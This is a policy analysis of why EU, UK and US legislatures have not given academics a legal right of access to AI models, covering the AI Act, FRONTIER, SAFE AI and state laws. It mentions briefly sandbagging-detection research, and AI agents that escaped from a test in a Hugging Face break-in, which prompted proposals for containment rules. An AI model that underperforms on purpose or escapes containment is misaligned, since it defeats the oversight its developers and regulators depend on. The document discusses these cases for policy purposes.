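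## Why legislatures have not granted the right

The EU and the UK have both passed laws on researchers' access to information held by online services, but neither they nor the US Congress has created a similar right for AI models. Legislators have said little about why, perhaps because they have seldom had to vote on the idea. The best-supported explanation is that the people pressing for AI laws mostly asked for other measures, usually mandatory audits. There is much less evidence that lawmakers considered such a right and rejected it because of lobbying or security fears.

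### What EU negotiators did with outside testing

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the law, access to developers' training data and, if necessary, source code. It also let bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents about high-risk systems, but it gave academics neither power.

The Council, which represents national governments, added rules on general-purpose AI to its position in December 2022, but left much of the detail for the Commission to settle later. Parliament came closer to requiring outside scrutiny in June 2023. Its text would have required developers of foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models, to evaluate them with appropriate methods, such as involving independent experts. The developer would have chosen the experts, who could not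 have demanded access themselves.

During the final negotiations that autumn, Spain, which led the talks for the Council, reportedly suggested that outside red-teamers should regularly test the most capable models. But negotiators were still arguing about whether to impose binding duties on developers of such models, and France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on codes of conduct instead. The compromise requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but an explanatory recital at the start of the Act says this testing can be internal or independent. The Act also lets academics and civil-society groups support the drafting of codes of practice, which gives them some influence over the rules but no access to the models.

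Negotiators therefore weakened the idea of outside testing, but none of the three institutions had formally asked for a researchers' right. Members of Parliament submitted more than 3,000 amendments in committee, and one of those amendments may have included such a right. If so, it did not win enough support to become part of Parliament's position.

EU lawmakers can't have overlooked the idea completely, because they had passed the DSA, which includes a right of access to platform data, only a year before the AI Act deal. The DSA's slow vetting can't have deterred them either, because researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 2025, after that deal.

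In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act but did not use it to add a research right. The proposal mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, reduced paperwork and gave the AI Office more supervisory work. Because the package was meant to lighten companies' obligations, it was unlikely to add a new one. AlgorithmWatch, which might have supported a research right, was objecting to the loss of existing disclosure rules.

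### Who would get access under the federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on topics from job training to cybersecurity. Its table of contents lists sections on independent audits, whistleblowers and the National AI Research Resource, but no heading refers to academic access to developers' models. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of the auditing scheme.

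The draft gave academics a small role. CAISI would have catalogued the testing methods that industry and academia use, and held meetings twice a year on evaluating AI, open to agencies, companies and "other stakeholders". A university team could have contributed its method for detecting sandbagging, but would have needed a developer's permission to try it on a closed model. Even CAISI would have relied partly on public information and whatever companies volunteered.

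The sponsors turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions neither a right for academics nor a safe harbor. The bill's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, contains three provisions that could still help academics:

- Expert panels could advise the government on which IVOs to license. The bill does not say who would sit on them, but academics would be obvious candidates.
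- Large developers would have to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test their safeguards.
- Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore let a university test an unreleased model without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires.

The last provision removes a possible excuse for refusing access, but a developer could still refuse without one.

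Two more proposals appeared in early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act and describe no right of access for researchers in any of the three, but their comparison is a short news article and could easily have left out a minor clause.

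The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and require a certain level of human oversight. Evaluators would probably have to follow a company's research from the inside to enforce such rules. That may be one reason the sponsors chose government evaluators, but they have not said so.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the models or data |
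|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised since July, not passed | IVOs |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December, not passed | IVOs, with government approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| California's SB 53 | Law | No compulsory outside examiner |
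| New York's RAISE Act | Law | No compulsory outside examiner |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Auditors hired by the developer |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Not passed | Vetted researchers, but only for platform data |

### How the state laws became a template

California's legislature first tried to require outside audits in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill focused on the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so the veto is weak evidence that he opposed outside scrutiny. An early version of the next bill, SB 53, also included audits, but the law Newsom signed in 2025 did not. If audits were difficult to pass in the state where most leading American developers are based, a right of access for academics would probably have been harder to pass.

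California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how far they involved third-party evaluators, but does not require them to involve any. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outside researchers who lose their accounts. It also started planning for CalCompute, a public computing service that could help academics pay for experiments on open-weight models but would not give them access to closed ones. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory outside scrutiny, but it assigns that work to auditors rather than academics.

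Later federal proposals borrowed heavily from these laws. The June draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. Politico observed that its language mirrors California's laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's draft, the June draft and FRONTIER all use the same thresholds for a catastrophe.

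Copying a state law is an easy way to write a bill that companies already know how to follow, but anything missing from the original tends to stay missing unless someone asks for it. This may be why so many proposals lack a right of access for researchers, even if nobody decided against it. No sponsor has described the process this way, however.

A state could still be the first to grant researchers a right of access, because all three current federal proposals leave room for stronger state laws. Developers could have argued that the July version of FRONTIER barred states from creating such a right. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

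### What happened to research access in earlier technology bills

Congress has considered a bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that would have given researchers a right of access, but only to data held by large internet companies. Supporters of the version introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2023 included Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Mitt Romney, a Republican. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

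Other bills lost similar provisions. Tech Policy Press reports that early Senate versions of the Kids Online Safety Act included a programme for academics and non-profits to request data from large platforms. The proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act made exceptions for public-interest research and reporting. Lawmakers had cut back or removed such measures by the time a House committee took up the children's safety bill and a new privacy bill in 2024. Advocates organised a letter campaign to restore them, with mixed results.

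This is the clearest evidence that American lawmakers have considered research access and decided to do without it, but it does not show why. Tech Policy Press notes that the bills faced broader disputes that might stop them anyway, and sponsors of a bill in trouble often drop whatever seems least essential. A right that mainly benefits researchers is easy to drop from a bill whose main stated purpose is to protect children.

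It also shows the risk of adding AI research to a bill on another subject. In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed doing this with a safe harbor for generative AI. They argued that companies test models before release but not adequately afterwards, when the models are part of products that keep changing. That is a good reason to protect outside researchers, but the proposal depended on a social media bill that had already struggled to pass. It also would have protected researchers without giving them access.

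### Has anyone campaigned for a right of access?

Some academics have supported a right of access for years, but the main campaigns in Congress have asked for other things. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about AI legislation, asking for binding safety standards set by the government, independent audits that companies cannot refuse, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They did not ask for a right of access or a safe harbor for researchers. Their examples of other measures that deserve attention were whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots.

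Many of the signatories might be expected to want such a right. They include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which helped run the sandbagging contest. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, also signed. The omission of a researchers' right suggests that the signatories consider other things more urgent, but not that they oppose one, since the letter calls its requests a minimum.

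Responses to the FRONTIER Act followed the same pattern:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July version would override state laws and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.
- Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers.
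- Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but wanted other improvements to the text.

Groups that specialise in auditing have an interest in laws that require audits. Judging by the public debate, university researchers have no comparable organisation working full-time on AI access in Washington. They have organised before, but the open letter of March 2024 asked companies for a safe harbor, and the European letter of April 2026 asked the AI Office to include them in its work.

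Lawmakers did hear from researchers. A statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes Representative Scott Peters as saying that input from "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" helped improve the June draft. The statement does not show whether researchers asked for access and failed to persuade the sponsors, or concentrated on other parts of the bill.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known proposal to amend FRONTIER was about containing AI systems, even though OpenAI's tight limits on the outside investigation might have put researcher access on the agenda. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add the containment rules. That is an understandable reaction to agents that had escaped from a test, because someone who fears that the next escape could be catastrophic will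 probably care more about preventing it than about who gets to study the records.

Demand for a legal right of access may be weak mainly because relatively few campaigners make deeper academic access their first priority. Groups that worry about catastrophe want someone who can stop a dangerous model, and an academic with a legal right to study it could only publish a warning. Groups that worry about children or consumers can already find many problems through ordinary accounts, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with ChatGPT.

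### Did companies lobby against it?

Developers have lobbied hard over who should test their models, but there is no good public evidence that they lobbied Congress against a right of access for academics. They may not have needed to, since no leading bill includes such a right. Private lobbying could also leave no trace, so the lack of evidence does not prove that they did none.

Anthropic's draft bill shows what one developer prefers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a company and its most capable models. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said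 it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June.

The draft drew strong criticism, mainly for limiting the government's power to stop dangerous models. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to change the draft. Outsiders can therefore influence a developer's lobbying when they agree on what they want, but they have not applied the same pressure over academic access.

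OpenAI's June proposal would instead have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Both companies therefore accept some outside scrutiny, but from a government agency or a limited group of evaluators. Either would be easier for a developer to deal with than an open-ended number of university teams, each with its own questions. This is a plausible commercial reason to prefer auditors, but it is an inference about the companies' motives.

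Companies may have had more influence through the access they offered. Schiff was already looking for ways to regulate Anthropic and OpenAI when they promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and said legislation should require it of every company. Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is a sensible way to regulate, but it starts from the kind of access developers were prepared to offer, and they had not offered to let academics choose what to study.

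The EU offers better evidence of resistance to regulation in general. The French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly so that European developers could compete, and some of those developers lobbied for lighter rules. This probably left less room for ambitious proposals on outside testing, but it does not show that anyone lobbied specifically against a right of access for academics.

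### Security fears and doubts about vetting

The American sponsors have not publicly cited security as a reason to keep academics out, though it would be a respectable one. Jacobs says that no industry should police itself, and Maloy wants an "outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Neither explains why academics should not do this checking alongside government evaluators.

The July text of FRONTIER suggests that its sponsors worried about leaks, because it would require the Under Secretary to create a secure way for IVOs to submit reports and procedures to protect trade secrets. If the sponsors were this concerned about reports from a few licensed firms, they would presumably worry about sharing model internals with dozens of universities. However, a research scheme could build on these precautions, so they do not show that the sponsors considered wider access too dangerous.

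Past misuse of data has not always stopped lawmakers from granting researchers access. Four years after the public learned about Cambridge Analytica, the EU passed the DSA, which regulates researchers' access to platform data instead of refusing it. AI models can be more dangerous than platform data, but a legislature worried only about the riskiest kinds of access could have granted a more limited right. Security fears therefore better explain why legislatures have withheld the deepest access than why they have granted no right at all.

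Doubts about vetting are even harder to find in the American record. FRONTIER would have the government vet IVOs, so its sponsors evidently believe that a public body can vet people who examine AI models. Vetting many small research teams might have seemed impractical because it would take more work than licensing a few firms, but that objection would be to the workload more than to the reliability of vetting.

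Writing new definitions would also cause delays. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. A law on research access would have to define who counts as a vetted researcher, what they may study and when a developer may object. A sponsor who wants to pass a bill quickly has a practical reason to leave research access out of it.

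### Why auditors appeal to lawmakers

The easiest explanation to find in the bills is that legislatures prefer auditors. Under the July version of FRONTIER, an IVO is accountable for its whole report and may not materially misrepresent its findings. Those findings could lead the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model.

A suspension could cost a developer a lot of money, so the bill limits how long an order lasts and lets the developer challenge it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A Secretary who had to justify an order would want evidence from an organisation whose methods the government had already approved. An academic paper could provide equally good evidence, but researchers would have no duty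 to produce it on time, or at all.

This is a good argument for having auditors, but their legal responsibility is easy to exaggerate. The July bill makes IVOs very difficult to sue, so their main incentive to act responsibly is the threat of losing their licence. A university team could face a similar penalty if a public body could withdraw the team's access.

The need for auditors also does not explain why researchers should have no right of access. Congress could require an IVO to report on catastrophic risks every six months and also let vetted academics study other questions. The two would compete for developers' staff time and perhaps for government attention, but neither would make the other unnecessary. The sponsors may have concluded that one form of outside scrutiny was enough for a first law.

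Any federal bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can reconsider whether to include a right of access for researchers. Beyer has invited experts to comment on the SAFE AI Act before then. A specific request for the right would at least make the sponsors decide whether to include it, and their answer would be better evidence of their reasons than anything they have said so far.
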